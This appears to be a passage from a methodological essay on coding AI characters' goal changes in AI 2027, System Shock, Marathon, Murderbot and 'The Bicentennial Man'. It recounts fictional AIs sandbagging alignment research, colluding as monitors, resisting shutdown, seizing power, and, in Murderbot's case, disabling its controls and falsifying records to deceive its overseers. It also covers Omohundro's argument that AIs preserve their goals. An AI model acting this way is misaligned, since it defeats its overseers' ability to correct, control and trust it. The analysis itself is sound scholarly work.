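The first distortion is reinterpretation, and the third is what Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. The second is an excuse that, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the model would not have accepted just after its alignment training. This comparison is in effect the same-situation test, and it gives a coder unusually direct evidence of a change. By the end, Agent-3 is trying more to look good to OpenBrain than to do good, but it isn't plotting against anyone.

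Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training, which rewards success at hard tasks and can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It comes to want to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid losing power. Unlike Agent-3, it understands that OpenBrain wants something else, and it is willing to deceive the company. It secretly does poor work on some of the research into controlling AIs, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of the Spec. (Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on this plan.)

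Agent-3 helps expose Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. A committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 stays in service and builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust. Agent-5 later agrees with its Chinese counterpart that a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with a more transparent model.

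"Goal drift" is the right code for the changes in Agent-3 and Agent-4, because neither the company nor the models set out to cause them. It is harder to say whether the misalignment was initial, because AI 2027 narrates the models' training, while most stories introduce an AI after its training. A better baseline than the first day of work is the first point at which the text gives a model goals of its own. The first day of work is not always a usable boundary, since Agent-2 works while its training continues, with new weights every day. By this measure, Agent-3 starts aligned and drifts, while Agent-4 inherits a misalignment and drifts further. If we counted from the day OpenBrain puts it to work, Agent-3 would be misaligned from the start.

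The main text of *AI 2027* calls Agent-4 misaligned "like all its predecessors", which seems to contradict this, but it defines misalignment more strictly. A model is misaligned there if it has not internalized the Spec in the right way, which can be true even of a mostly well-behaved assistant.

### One character or several?

Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 could be read as one character that slowly goes bad. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. The passage that introduces Agent-5 sounds like self-modification, since Agent-4 finally understands its own mind and untangles its circuits into something more rational, and the result is Agent-5.

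But Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 also exist side by side. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 and reports suspicious behaviour to the humans. Agent-4 remains in use as a monitor after Agent-5 arrives, and colludes with it. According to a note in *AI 2027*, the last two also have different goals: Agent-4 has a muddle of drives and ideals, while Agent-5 has the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It is therefore better to treat the three as separate characters. The goals of Agent-3 and Agent-4 change during training, and only Agent-5 appears to keep the goal it started with.

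This suggests a rule for successors. If somebody alters an existing AI, the coder continues the same record. If somebody copies an AI or builds a new one, the coder starts a new record, noting the predecessor and how the new AI got its goals. Agent-2 has a single record that covers its daily updates, and HAL has one that covers Chandra's repairs, but Agent-4 and Agent-5 each get a new record. A successor's baseline is its own earliest goals, even if it inherits another AI's memories.

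Under this rule, the coder would oddly record one drifting character instead of two if OpenBrain had retrained Agent-3 itself rather than a copy, even though the same goals would have emerged. The note about the predecessor reduces this problem, since a researcher can use it to reconstruct the whole line. Coding the line as one character would be worse, particularly in the slowdown ending. There, OpenBrain shuts down a treacherous AI and builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned, and then Safer-2, which is aligned. A single entry would misrepresent these replacements as one character's growth.

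Agent-4 is also a collective of about 300,000 copies. The individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself. AI 2027 attributes the plans and the deception to the collective, so the collective is the character to code. An individual copy needs a separate record only if a story gives it its own role.

| Question | Golem XIV | Agent-3 | Agent-4 | Agent-5 |
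|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | Cannot be determined; its assignment was military | To be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant | Those of Agent-3 when OpenBrain copied it | To make the world safe for Agent-4 |
| 2. What are they at the end? | To understand, as far as the lectures show | To look good to OpenBrain | To keep researching, growing and gaining influence | The same |
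| 3. What caused the difference? | Perhaps greater intelligence, if there was a change | Goal drift in training | Goal drift in further training | There is none |
| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | The Pentagon's intentions: misaligned. The public's interests: arguably aligned | The Spec: misaligned, but not hostile | The Spec: misaligned and hostile | Agent-4's intentions: aligned. The Spec and humanity's interests: misaligned |
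| 5. How does the narration judge it? | The invented documents disagree | As a failure of training | With alarm | With irony, then horror |
| 6. Which passages support each answer? | Creve's foreword; the forewarning; the lectures | The appendix on alignment over time | The same appendix; the sabotaged research | The design of Agent-5; the note on its goal; the race ending |

In Agent-5's column, "designers' intentions" would be ambiguous unless it named the designer. OpenBrain believes it is getting an AI that follows the Spec, but Agent-4 designs Agent-5 and gets the AI it wanted. Agent-5 is much like Ash, who betrayed his crew while faithfully serving his company.

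### Why an AI would keep its goals

Many stories treat a change of goals as a natural result of self-improvement. In contrast, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues in his well-known paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly all self-improving systems will try to protect their goals from modification, because an agent has to judge any proposed change by its current goals.

The hospital scheduler in *The Rewrite*, one of the invented stories at the start, illustrates this. Its goal is shorter waiting lists, and it is considering editing itself so that its goal becomes control of the schedule. After the edit, it would shorten the lists only when that helped it stay in control, so the edit is a bad choice by its present goal. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and let *V* be the proposed replacement. The agent compares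 the *U* it can expect if it keeps *U* with the *U* it can expect if it adopts *V*. A future self that aims at *U* will normally produce more of it than one that aims at something else, so the agent keeps *U*.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all in cases where the goal itself matters, apart from the actions it leads to. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to want nothing. An agent very short of storage might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. An agent facing threats might gain by making itself vengeful, if its enemies can see the change and decide to leave it alone.

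*The Rewrite* doesn't clearly fit any of these exceptions. The scheduler thinks that a version of itself with control as a goal would get more done, but it could seek control as a means to shorter lists without making control a goal in itself. The story would make more sense, and would fit the third exception, if the surgeons could read the scheduler's code and would give way only to a machine that could not be persuaded to change its mind.

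A story can also explain the change in ways that don't conflict with Omohundro's argument. The AI might misjudge what a rewrite will do. Someone else might make the change, as OpenBrain's training does to Agent-3, which isn't introspective enough to notice how far its goals have moved. Or the AI might have no settled goal to protect. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals, and imagines a chess-playing machine that also has to play checkers and must decide how to weigh the two. Golem's loss of interest might be a clarification of this kind, if it ever held the military's inconsistent aims as its own. (An AI that removes only an outside control on its behaviour, as Murderbot does, isn't changing its goals at all.)

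Agent-4 has the same problem as the chess machine on a larger scale. It can't tell which of its many preferences are its real goals, so it leaves the question for later and builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 in the meantime. Agent-5's goal differs from Agent-4's because Agent-4 is trying to preserve its goals before it can state them. The plan largely works. Agent-5 later finishes rewiring its own mind with no reported change of goal, and after the humans are gone, the Earth's surface becomes Agent-4's idea of utopia, full of laboratories and data centres.

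*AI 2027 Response* argues that Agent-4 would hesitate to make itself obsolete unless it had completely solved how to align Agent-5. The paper estimates a 7.4 per cent chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 sufficiently within the month the story allows, and a 21.3 per cent chance that Agent-4 would believe it had succeeded. These figures are guesses, but the objection follows from Omohundro's argument, since an unreliable successor threatens an agent's goals just as a careless rewrite does. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes the opposite case, in which a weaker AI might destroy itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals. The label should follow the story, in which Agent-4 succeeds, so a coder doesn't have to decide how likely that success is.

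For the same reason, a coder shouldn't reject a change that a story clearly shows just because a rational agent would have avoided it. Characters can be irrational, and people often make choices that they know will alter what they care about. Omohundro's argument is more useful when the story doesn't show what happened. For example, an apparently loyal AI might rewrite itself offstage and come back hostile. If it chose the rewrite freely and understood what it was doing, it may well have had hostile goals already, so the coder should look for signs that the story is revealing those goals before recording a change.

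### Is a forecast fiction?

*AI 2027* has an invented company, invented AIs and a plot with two endings, but Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They drew on trend data, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. One of the colleagues, the blogger Scott Alexander, then rewrote the material to make it engaging. His summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* introduces the events with "we think that", which presents them as predictions.

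Whether AI 2027 belongs in a fiction category depends on what the category is for. Someone surveying how novelists imagine AI should leave it out, because it would add a professional forecast to a sample of stories. Someone studying what language models learn from narratives about AI should include it, because its example of an AI deceiving its makers is just as vivid in training data even though it comes from a forecast. AI 2027 also remarks that science-fiction tropes seem to influence how real AIs behave.

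Two fields would serve both researchers. The first records whether a text narrates invented events. The second records what it claims about the real world, with "nothing", "forecast" and "recommendation" among the options. *AI 2027* is an invented narrative that makes a forecast. The "recommendation" option is needed because the same team also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox present as what the team thinks should happen. *Golem XIV* is an invented narrative that makes no such forecast, but it is nearly as unusual as fiction, since much of it is a philosophical essay in the form of lectures.

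The forecast's accuracy shouldn't affect these labels, because a failed forecast is still a forecast. But Kokotajlo and colleagues have kept clarifying and updating their timeline, which novelists rarely do, and this is good evidence that the text belongs under "forecast". In November 2025, they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In a 2026 update, Kokotajlo's organisation, AI Futures Project, reported that AI coding had recently advanced faster than it expected.

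Later scenarios can also reuse the same names under different assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) brings back OpenBrain but gives it two strong competitors, each only a month behind. Under the rule for sequels, a coder should treat it as a separate work. The two endings of *AI 2027* can share one record for Agent-4 up to the committee's vote, but each needs its own labels after that because Agent-5 exists in only one of them.

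## Tampering and gradual corruption in System Shock and Marathon

In *AI 2027*, training changes the models' goals by accident. People play a more direct part in two computer games from 1994. In *System Shock*, a hacker removes the ethical constraints of SHODAN, the AI in charge of a space station, and she becomes a villain who turns on everyone aboard. In *Marathon*, the AI Durandal runs the doors and other routine systems of a colony ship. He goes through a slow upheaval called rampancy, perhaps because a scientist mistreated him, and ends up as an unreliable ally.

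### What the hack did to SHODAN

The player of *System Shock* is the hacker. Edward Diego, an executive at the company that owns the station, gets him to remove SHODAN's constraints, and six months later he has to stop her. According to SF Encyclopedia's *System Shock* entry, each time he defeats one of her plans to attack Earth, he discovers that she is preparing a more dangerous weapon.

The hack only removes constraints, yet SHODAN soon has aims that go far beyond running a station. Constraints limit what an AI will do in pursuit of its goals, so removing them should leave the goals unchanged. A coder therefore needs one entry for the removed constraints and another for the new aims.

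The same-situation test doesn't settle whether those aims were latent, already present in SHODAN but held in check by her constraints. With the constraints in place, the early SHODAN would presumably not have attacked anyone, so something changed, but it could have been her aims or only the limits on them. The coder can run the test again and ask what the early SHODAN would have done without constraints. In most stories, the coder would have to guess. *System Shock* comes close to showing the answer in the moments after the hack, because nothing else about her has had time to change. She says, "I re-examine my priorities", and draws new conclusions, which sounds more like an AI working out what to want than one carrying out an old plan.

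The 2023 remake has better evidence for latent aims. In a log dated 18 June 2072, transcribed on the wiki page *Discovery*, SHODAN says that Diego now understands her "true nature". TV Tropes describes her as evil by choice from the moment she loses her constraints. But SHODAN makes her remark after the change, and a character who enjoys what she has become may well call it her real self. The same log suggests that at least one of her plans is new. She has learned of a virus that Diego made and tried to hide, and she plans to improve it and "usher in new life". She could hardly have planned this before she knew about the virus, although she may always have wanted to remake living things.

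The right answer on latency is therefore "cannot be determined". The label "value corruption" applies either way, because her constraints changed for the worse even if her goals did not.

Three characters share responsibility. Diego ordered the hack, apparently to cover up his work on the virus. In the forum thread *System Shock 1 Story Question*, someone who said he had been one of the game's programmers guessed that Diego wanted to use SHODAN in a power struggle at the company. The hacker carried out the order. SF Encyclopedia says he caused SHODAN's insanity unintentionally. That is fair for the killings, but he did intend to remove her constraints. Diego's responsibility grows later. According to Giant Bomb's *Edward Diego*, he offers to cooperate once SHODAN starts killing the crew, and betrays colleagues to save himself. She then turns him into a loyal cyborg, after which he may no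 longer be acting by choice.

SHODAN plans the attacks herself. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she could still care about people without her constraints, and coders are unlikely to agree on that. They are more likely to agree on who ordered the tampering, who did it, what each of them intended and who did the later harm, so recording those facts is better than naming one responsible party.

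### Durandal's three stages

*Marathon* tells its story mostly through messages on computer terminals. One shows an extract by a fictional scholar, James B. Miller, who divides rampancy into three stages, each named after the AI's main emotion: melancholia, anger and jealousy. The AI grows more intelligent and more destructive as it passes through them. Miller admits nobody knows whether the destructive impulses come from the growth of the AI's psyche or are a side effect of its increased thinking. Harassment and threats speed up the process. A stable rampant AI is the "Holy Grail" of the field, but in 250 years nobody has come close to achieving one.

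During the game, alien slavers called the Pfhor attack the ship with the help of the S'pht, a people they have enslaved. Two other shipboard AIs, Tycho and Leela, report on Durandal's condition.

| Period | Evidence for the stage | What Durandal does |
|---|---|---|
| Before rampancy | None, because someone deleted his early records | Unknown |
| Melancholia | Tycho's garbled message that Durandal has been rampant for years, and that the scientist Bernard Strauss controlled him by delaying the second stage | Hides his growth from Strauss |
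| Anger | Leela's announcement during the attack | Boasts on a hidden terminal that he brought the aliens to the ship |
| Jealousy | Leela's suspicion later in the game, repeated in her last message | Sends the player against the Pfhor, then leaves with the S'pht in a captured ship |
| Seventeen years later, in *Marathon 2: Durandal* (1995) | His own signature, "Still Rampant" | Guides the player through a new campaign against the Pfhor |

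Durandal's most harmful act, attracting the Pfhor, is the hardest to date. He boasts about it after Leela has announced the second stage, but he must have done it earlier. Fans disagree even about when the first stage began. UrsusArctos (2022), in a forum thread, thinks he was melancholic throughout the ship's 300-year voyage. The post also quotes a rival theory that Strauss began experimenting on him only after waking from stasis, 22 years before the attack. The dates on the terminals don't help, because they give the year as 2337 in both games. Coders should leave the act undated, even though it seems to suit the angry stage.

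The names of the stages are also a poor guide to how Durandal treats people. In the third and supposedly worst stage, he arms the player against the invading Pfhor and lectures him about freedom. He has calculated that the universe will eventually collapse and intends to escape. *Tour of Duty* (PerseusSpartacus, 2013) reproduces the final messages, sent as the Pfhor attack is failing. In them, Durandal signs off with "Love and kisses", while Leela fears what he might do with the ship he has taken.

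Going through the same stages doesn't guarantee the same result either. The S'pht revive Tycho after the attack and try to copy the course of Durandal's rampancy exactly, but Tycho goes insane. *Re: Durandal, Tycho and Strauss* (Godot, 2022) quotes a 1995 post in which Jason Jones, one of the game's designers, explained that this was meant to show that Durandal's condition was unique.

A single label for the whole arc would therefore mislead. "Value corruption" fits an AI that exposes thousands of people to slavers, but it doesn't account for his later fight against them. "Growth" ignores the people who died. "Misaligned with his designers' intentions" is probably true from the first stage onwards, since nobody built him to plot against the crew, but it doesn't distinguish between the stages.

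Durandal's starting point is also missing. Leela reports that someone else deleted his pre-launch records before he became rampant. The game's manual, online as *Marathon Manual* (2022), does not show him healthy either. In its introductory story, he warns an approaching shuttle to abort its landing, and the pilot realizes from his faint chuckle that something is badly wrong.

### When the narration respects the result

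Durandal is funny and often right, and he gives the player most of the instructions in the second game. Fandom, a fan wiki, says that he is cruel but not mainly evil, and that he never abuses people without an ulterior motive. Bullet Points Monthly (2026) goes further and says that he starts to sound like the hero, an indignant service worker who has seen through his bosses. Durandal similarly complains that his makers built him as a tool and denied him freedom.

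Coders can record this respect under framing, but they should judge every phase of his conduct by the same standard before applying others. If that standard is the crew's interests, Durandal becomes much worse when he attracts the Pfhor, and his later help doesn't bring back the dead. His alliance with the S'pht is probably a great improvement if he is judged by their interests instead.

Players may also admire Durandal's intelligence and independence while doubting that his goals have improved. In the second game, he still threatens to teleport the player into space for dawdling. Players' respect alone is therefore not enough to make his arc an example of growth. The next two characters, Murderbot and Andrew Martin, are clearer examples.

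### Pace, cause and reversibility

Pace should describe how the change happens in the story's own time, regardless of the order in which the audience learns about it. SHODAN's change is sudden because one event separates her old conduct from her new conduct, even though players piece it together over many hours. A change is staged if the work shows at least one distinct state between the first and the last. Durandal's change is staged because he behaves differently in different periods; Miller's terminology alone would not be enough. A change is continuous if the signs accumulate without a clear boundary, as in the novel's account of HAL's deterioration. Goals and constraints can change at different speeds. SHODAN loses her constraints at once, while some of her plans take weeks to form.

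The codes for cause need firmer boundaries:

- Outside tampering means that someone other than the AI deliberately alters its program or constraints.
- Decay means that age, wear or an accident changes the AI without anyone intending it.
- Mistreatment means that people change the AI by how they treat it, without altering its program.

Mistreatment counts as value corruption only if the work presents it as injuring the AI. An AI that slowly comes to hate a cruel owner may have drifted, or may have a good reason to resist. SHODAN's new aims would technically count as goal drift because nobody set out to give them to her, but they followed from a deliberate alteration. Tampering should take precedence when the work connects the new aims to the alteration.

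For Durandal, the coder has to list several causes and who proposes each. Tycho mentions Strauss's "abuse" and Durandal's shame on Mars. In the first game, Durandal says that bypassing his thought control circuitry made him rampant, but not who bypassed it. The bypass was self-modification if he did it himself and tampering if Strauss did. In the second game, Durandal credits a chance discovery by humans. Mistreatment plausibly sped up his rampancy, but Miller's text doesn't say that mistreatment can start it.

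Reversibility applies to the change in the AI, not to the harm it has done. "Reversed" means that the work shows the AI regaining its earlier goals or constraints, as HAL arguably does after Chandra's repairs. "Reversible" means that the work establishes a way to restore them but nobody uses it. "Irreversible" means that an attempt to restore them fails or a reliable character rules it out. Everything else is "not shown", including SHODAN in the 1994 game, where the hacker destroys her without trying to restore her constraints. Strauss's control over Durandal doesn't count as reversal because it only delays the change. Durandal's later steadiness doesn't count either, because he never goes back to being content with operating doors.

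The *Halo* games use the word "rampancy" for something closer to dying. In *Halo 4* (2012), Cortana, the AI who accompanies the soldier Master Chief, has outlived the seven years that AIs like her normally last. She has outbursts and loses control of herself, but keeps trying to protect him and sacrifices herself to save him. This decay mainly affects her abilities and self-control. In *Halo 5: Guardians* (2015), she returns cured and tries to impose peace on the galaxy by force. A coder who blamed rampancy for her new aims would have to explain why they appear after the cure. "Rampancy" is therefore a poor choice for a separate code, although it is useful as a search term.

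| Question | SHODAN | Durandal in *Marathon* | Durandal up to *Marathon 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | Cannot be determined; her assignment was to run the station | Cannot be determined; his assignment was routine ship functions | The same |
| 2. What are they at the end? | To rule and to remake life | To be free and to outlast the universe | Probably the same, along with defeating the Pfhor |
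| 3. What caused the difference? | Outside tampering | Disputed: mistreatment, tampering or self-modification | Disputed, with a chance discovery added |
| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | The crew's interests: misaligned after the hack | The crew's interests: misaligned when he attracts the Pfhor. The interests of the S'pht: arguably aligned by the end | Humanity's interests: mixed. The interests of the S'pht: arguably aligned |
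| 5. How does the narration judge it? | With horror | With fear and amusement | With wary respect |
| 6. Which passages support each answer? | The hack; the log about the virus | The reports by Tycho and Leela; Durandal's speeches on freedom | His remarks on Strauss; his signature |
| Pace | Sudden loss of constraints; later growth of aims | Staged | Staged |
| Reversibility | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

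### Finding the evidence in a game

A game can scatter its story instead of presenting it in order as a novel does, so two careful players can finish *System Shock* or *Marathon* with different evidence. In Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history of *System Shock*, its makers recall that they couldn't find a good way to write conversations, so they killed off the characters and let players find their logs. *Marathon* mixes past and present in its terminals, and Sinclair (1995), who created an online archive of them, warns that some are hard to find and others hard to interpret.

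Players of *System Shock* may not all have encountered the same text. The game first appeared on floppy disks with written logs and later on CD with recorded ones, and most of the logs differ between the two versions, according to The Cutting Room Floor, a site about unused game material. One of SHODAN's orders also changes with the difficulty setting. Her best-known speech, in which she calls herself a "perfect, immortal machine", comes from a sound test in the CD installer, and the player never receives the matching e-mail.

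A coder can miss an AI character's change of heart in *Halo 3* (2007). Halopedia's *Terminal (Halo 3)* describes an ancient AI, Mendicant Bias, whose hostile messages to its makers vary with the difficulty level. In a message hidden in the last terminal, it apologises for its betrayal and promises to help the player escape. A player who never finds this message would record Mendicant Bias as a traitor throughout.

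A coder should therefore name the version and work from a complete transcript, marking each passage as unavoidable, optional or unused. All but the unused passages count as part of the work. "Not shown" then means that the evidence is absent from the transcript, not just from a single playthrough. Branches need separate labels, like the two endings of *AI 2027*. SF Encyclopedia's *Marathon Trilogy* counts at least three alternate timelines in *Marathon Infinity* (1996), and in one of them another AI controls the player's character.

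Someone labelling training text will mostly see summaries and fan discussion, which often give definite answers to questions the game leaves open. The Fandom page says that Strauss deliberately made Durandal rampant in search of a stable rampant AI. *Bernhard Strauss*, a page collecting the relevant terminals, concludes that nobody can substantiate this, because Durandal says Strauss would have crushed him if Strauss had known he was growing. CyberAcme's *Rampancy* lists a hypothetical fourth stage, "metastability", which isn't in Miller's text. It also notes that the 2026 game *Marathon* calls rampancy "Advanced Intelligence Systems Degradation", which favours reading it as decay. Bullet Points Monthly places the three emotions before rampancy, although Miller makes them stages of it.

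As with web summaries of *2001*, the Fandom page should get its own label, even though the game's label stays "disputed". The page's label should be either "outside tampering" or "mistreatment", depending on how it describes what Strauss did.

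## Growth in The Murderbot Diaries and The Bicentennial Man

Murderbot and Andrew Martin have a stronger claim to growth than Durandal, who wins players' respect without clearly becoming better. Murderbot, the narrator of Martha Wells's series *The Murderbot Diaries*, disables the device that enforces its obedience, and then mostly protects people and watches serials. Andrew, the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), goes to court for his freedom, replaces his metal body, and finally arranges to die so that people will accept him as human. Both stories present these changes favorably, so a coder needs a way to judge the changes independently of that framing.

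### What changes in Murderbot

Murderbot is a SecUnit, a security guard made of machinery and cloned human tissue, which a company rents out to survey teams. Its governor module was designed to punish it for disobeying or straying more than a hundred metres from its clients. *All Systems Red* (Wells, 2017), the first book, begins about four years after Murderbot hacked the module. Murderbot remarks that it could have become a mass murderer, but it discovered the company's entertainment channels and has spent nearly 35,000 hours on them. It also keeps doing its job, and it hides the hack because the company would cut it up for parts.

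The module restrains a construct's actions but not its desires. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, infer this from a scene in the second book, *Artificial Condition*. A ComfortUnit with a working module wants to kill its owner, who knows this but keeps it anyway. Disabling the module is self-modification, but it needn't change any goals, as with the removal of SHODAN's constraints. A coder who wants to record growth therefore has to find a change somewhere else.

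The rescue in the first chapter of *All Systems Red* is poor evidence that Murderbot's values change. A huge creature bursts out of a crater, and Murderbot pulls a scientist from its mouth and coaxes her terrified colleague up the slope. But guarding clients is Murderbot's job, and it notes that the emergency signals would have taken priority even if its governor module had worked. The short story "Compulsory" (2018) offers better evidence. The control system orders Murderbot to stay where it is while a miner is about to die in a shaft, and Murderbot goes down after the miner anyway, without quite knowing why. Even so, Murderbot may always have wanted to save people and only lacked the freedom to do it.

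Murderbot's feelings about particular people change more clearly. In the first chapter, it wants its clients to leave it alone. When it plays back a recording of the rescue, it is astonished that it asked the frightened man whether he had children, and it wonders if it has been watching too much media. By the fourth book, *Exit Strategy*, it no longer works for these clients, but it sets out to rescue them from a hostile company. Nobody, including Murderbot, planned this attachment, so it counts as goal drift as well as possible growth. This change belongs mainly in the label for the series, since *All Systems Red* contains only its beginnings.

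The series also gives two accounts of the hack. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot explains that it lost control of its systems and killed a group of clients. The company then installed a new module, and Murderbot says, "I hacked it so that it wouldn't happen again." In the sequel, it is less certain. The company erased part of Murderbot's memory, and it worries that it may have disabled the module in order to kill. It returns to the mine where the deaths occurred and learns that malware sent by a rival installation to delay a shipment had spread to the SecUnits, and that the killings happened before the hack.

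### What changes in Andrew

Andrew begins as a servant in the Martin household. The younger daughter, Little Miss, asks him to carve her a pendant, and he shows a talent his makers can't explain. He says he enjoys carving, meaning that it makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily. The family helps him sell his work, and he offers the money for his freedom. After a legal fight, a judge rules that nobody has the right to deny freedom to a mind "advanced enough to grasp the concept and desire the state".

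The ruling changes Andrew's legal status but not his programming. He starts wearing clothes to be more like a human, but he still has to follow the Three Laws. When two strangers tell him to undress and take himself apart, he can't refuse, and only the arrival of Little Miss's son saves him. Over the following decades, he moves into an android body and designs artificial organs for himself that people can use too. Then he asks the World Legislature to declare him a man. Many legislators object that he is immortal, so he has a surgeon alter his brain to make it fail by his two-hundredth birthday. The legislature then declares him a man before he dies.

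The same-situation test gives a clearer result for Andrew than for Murderbot. When he was a household servant, Andrew would have declined the fatal operation, because the Third Law required him to preserve himself and he didn't yet want anything the operation could get him. His goals have changed, but it is harder to decide whether they have improved.

### Four tests for growth

Coders need a stated standard to classify a change as growth, and these two characters suggest four tests. The tests are a proposal, although philosophers have written about most of the ideas behind them.

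- The results test asks whether the change leaves those it affects better off.
- The authorization test asks whether the people the AI answers to, such as its owners or makers, endorse the change.
- The earlier-self test asks whether the AI before the change would endorse what it became.
- The process test asks whether reasons and experience produced the change, as opposed to damage or manipulation.

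The list leaves out the AI's opinion of itself after the change because almost every changed character would approve of itself. SHODAN, for example, is delighted with what she has become. A character's later disapproval can still count against the change, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work helps explain why.

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. In Frankfurt's terms, the addict identifies with his desire to resist the drug. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College page, Frankfurt allows him to describe the craving as "a force other than his own". On this account, people act of their own free will when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by. An AI that is horrified by its new urges resembles the unwilling addict, which is a good reason to doubt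 that it has grown.

The best-known objection is a regress. If a desire becomes mine because a higher desire backs it, it is unclear why that higher desire is mine unless a still higher one backs it. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later required only satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance. In *Harry Frankfurt on identification and identity*, Enríquez (2017) follows his thinking further, to commitments that people impose on themselves but can hardly control. Murderbot's unexplained descent into the mine shaft could come from such a commitment.

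Satisfaction is a risky standard for AI characters, because a skilled tamperer could remove a character's restlessness. This resembles another standard objection to Frankfurt, that he ignores where a person's attitudes came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) contrasts his view with those of John Christman and Alfred Mele, who stress a person's ability to evaluate and adjust their motives. On their view, someone whose upbringing left them unable to question their attitudes would be under the control of their "programmers".

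The process test builds on that second objection. It can check whether the AI was able to question its new values and would have dropped them for a good reason. It can't require the values to have no outside source, since every AI has programmers.

### Asking the earlier self

The earlier-self test is also difficult to apply, because an agent may be unable to judge a life it hasn't yet lived. L. A. Paul develops this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using the choice of whether to become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what you care about. The vampires you know may all recommend it, but they have vampires' preferences. Paul concludes that you can't choose rationally in the usual way, by estimating how much you would value living each outcome, and can only decide whether you want to discover who you would become.

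Critics reply that you can have evidence about an outcome without being able to imagine what it would be like. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for example, can learn a lot from surveys and from friends with similar temperaments. This is a strong reply for common human choices, but it helps Murderbot less, because a SecUnit could hardly ask others about life without a governor module. In "Compulsory", Murderbot reports that getting free will after having 93 per cent of its behaviour controlled does "weird things" to its impulse control. It probably couldn't have predicted this before the hack, let alone known whether it would mind.

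In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues more optimistically that people can work their way towards values they don't yet hold. A student may take a music class because she wants to love music that currently bores her. She can't yet say what is good about it, so part of her reason for listening must come from the person she is trying to become. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" and thinks it is rational to act on them. A common objection is that ordinary reasons, such as curiosity or trust in a teacher, explain the student's behaviour just as well. For a coder, it matters more that people can also aspire to something bad, since a cult recruit may work just as patiently towards values he doesn't yet understand.

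Andrew fits Callard's description closely. He wants to be human long before he knows what that involves, and he practises by wearing clothes and enlarging his vocabulary. He can count as having grown even though his earlier self didn't fully share his later values, provided that self was already aspiring to them. This is true only from the middle of the story, because he had no ambition to be human when he was a servant carving the pendant.

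A coder also needs to know how far to go in guessing what the earlier self would have thought. Yudkowsky (2004) offers a useful scale in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, although he devised it for a different purpose. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, then, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and calls his choice of box A his decision. The distance between the two is short if Fred would readily agree once somebody explained, medium if he would need long education and argument, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

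LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main objections to the proposal: people's values may not converge, and it would be extremely hard to implement. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Convergence is less of a problem for a single character, but implementation is arguably harder in fiction. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind, while a coder has only a few scenes and could easily invent the character's opinions.

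Yudkowsky also warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that disagreement is final. The same limit suits the earlier-self test. A coder should record endorsement only if the early AI would readily accept the change, refusal if the story shows it refusing or gives it an obvious reason to refuse, and "cannot be determined" in all other cases.

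### Where the tests disagree

Murderbot passes the results test, since several people would have died without it and the company that rents it out loses the most. But it takes risks with other people's safety. At the end of *Artificial Condition*, it disables the governor module of a ComfortUnit that had wanted to kill its owner, and insists only that the unit not hurt anyone on that transit ring. Slocombe and Dennis point out that Murderbot couldn't enforce a wider ban.

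Murderbot's hack fails the authorization test because the company forbids it. After the rescue in the mine, Murderbot also deceives the people in charge by altering the control system's records to show that the system ordered the rescue. The scientists in *All Systems Red* eventually learn about the hack and keep working with Murderbot, and their leader, Dr Mensah, arranges to buy it from the company. A coder should record their approval as a later endorsement. They weren't Murderbot's clients at the time of the hack, so they couldn't have authorized it.

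Murderbot's two changes have different results on the earlier-self test. It chose to hack its module, so it presumably endorsed being free of it, but it didn't choose to become fond of people, and we can't know what it would have thought of that while the module still controlled it. The process behind both changes was fairly good. Murderbot had a good reason for the hack, although it acted on a damaged memory, and it became attached to the scientists by living with people who treat it decently.

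Andrew's authorization gets weaker as he gets older. His owner reluctantly agrees to his freedom, and a court confirms it. His manufacturer gives him the android body only after his lawyer threatens legal action. Nobody in authority approves the last operation, and he tells the legislature about it afterward.

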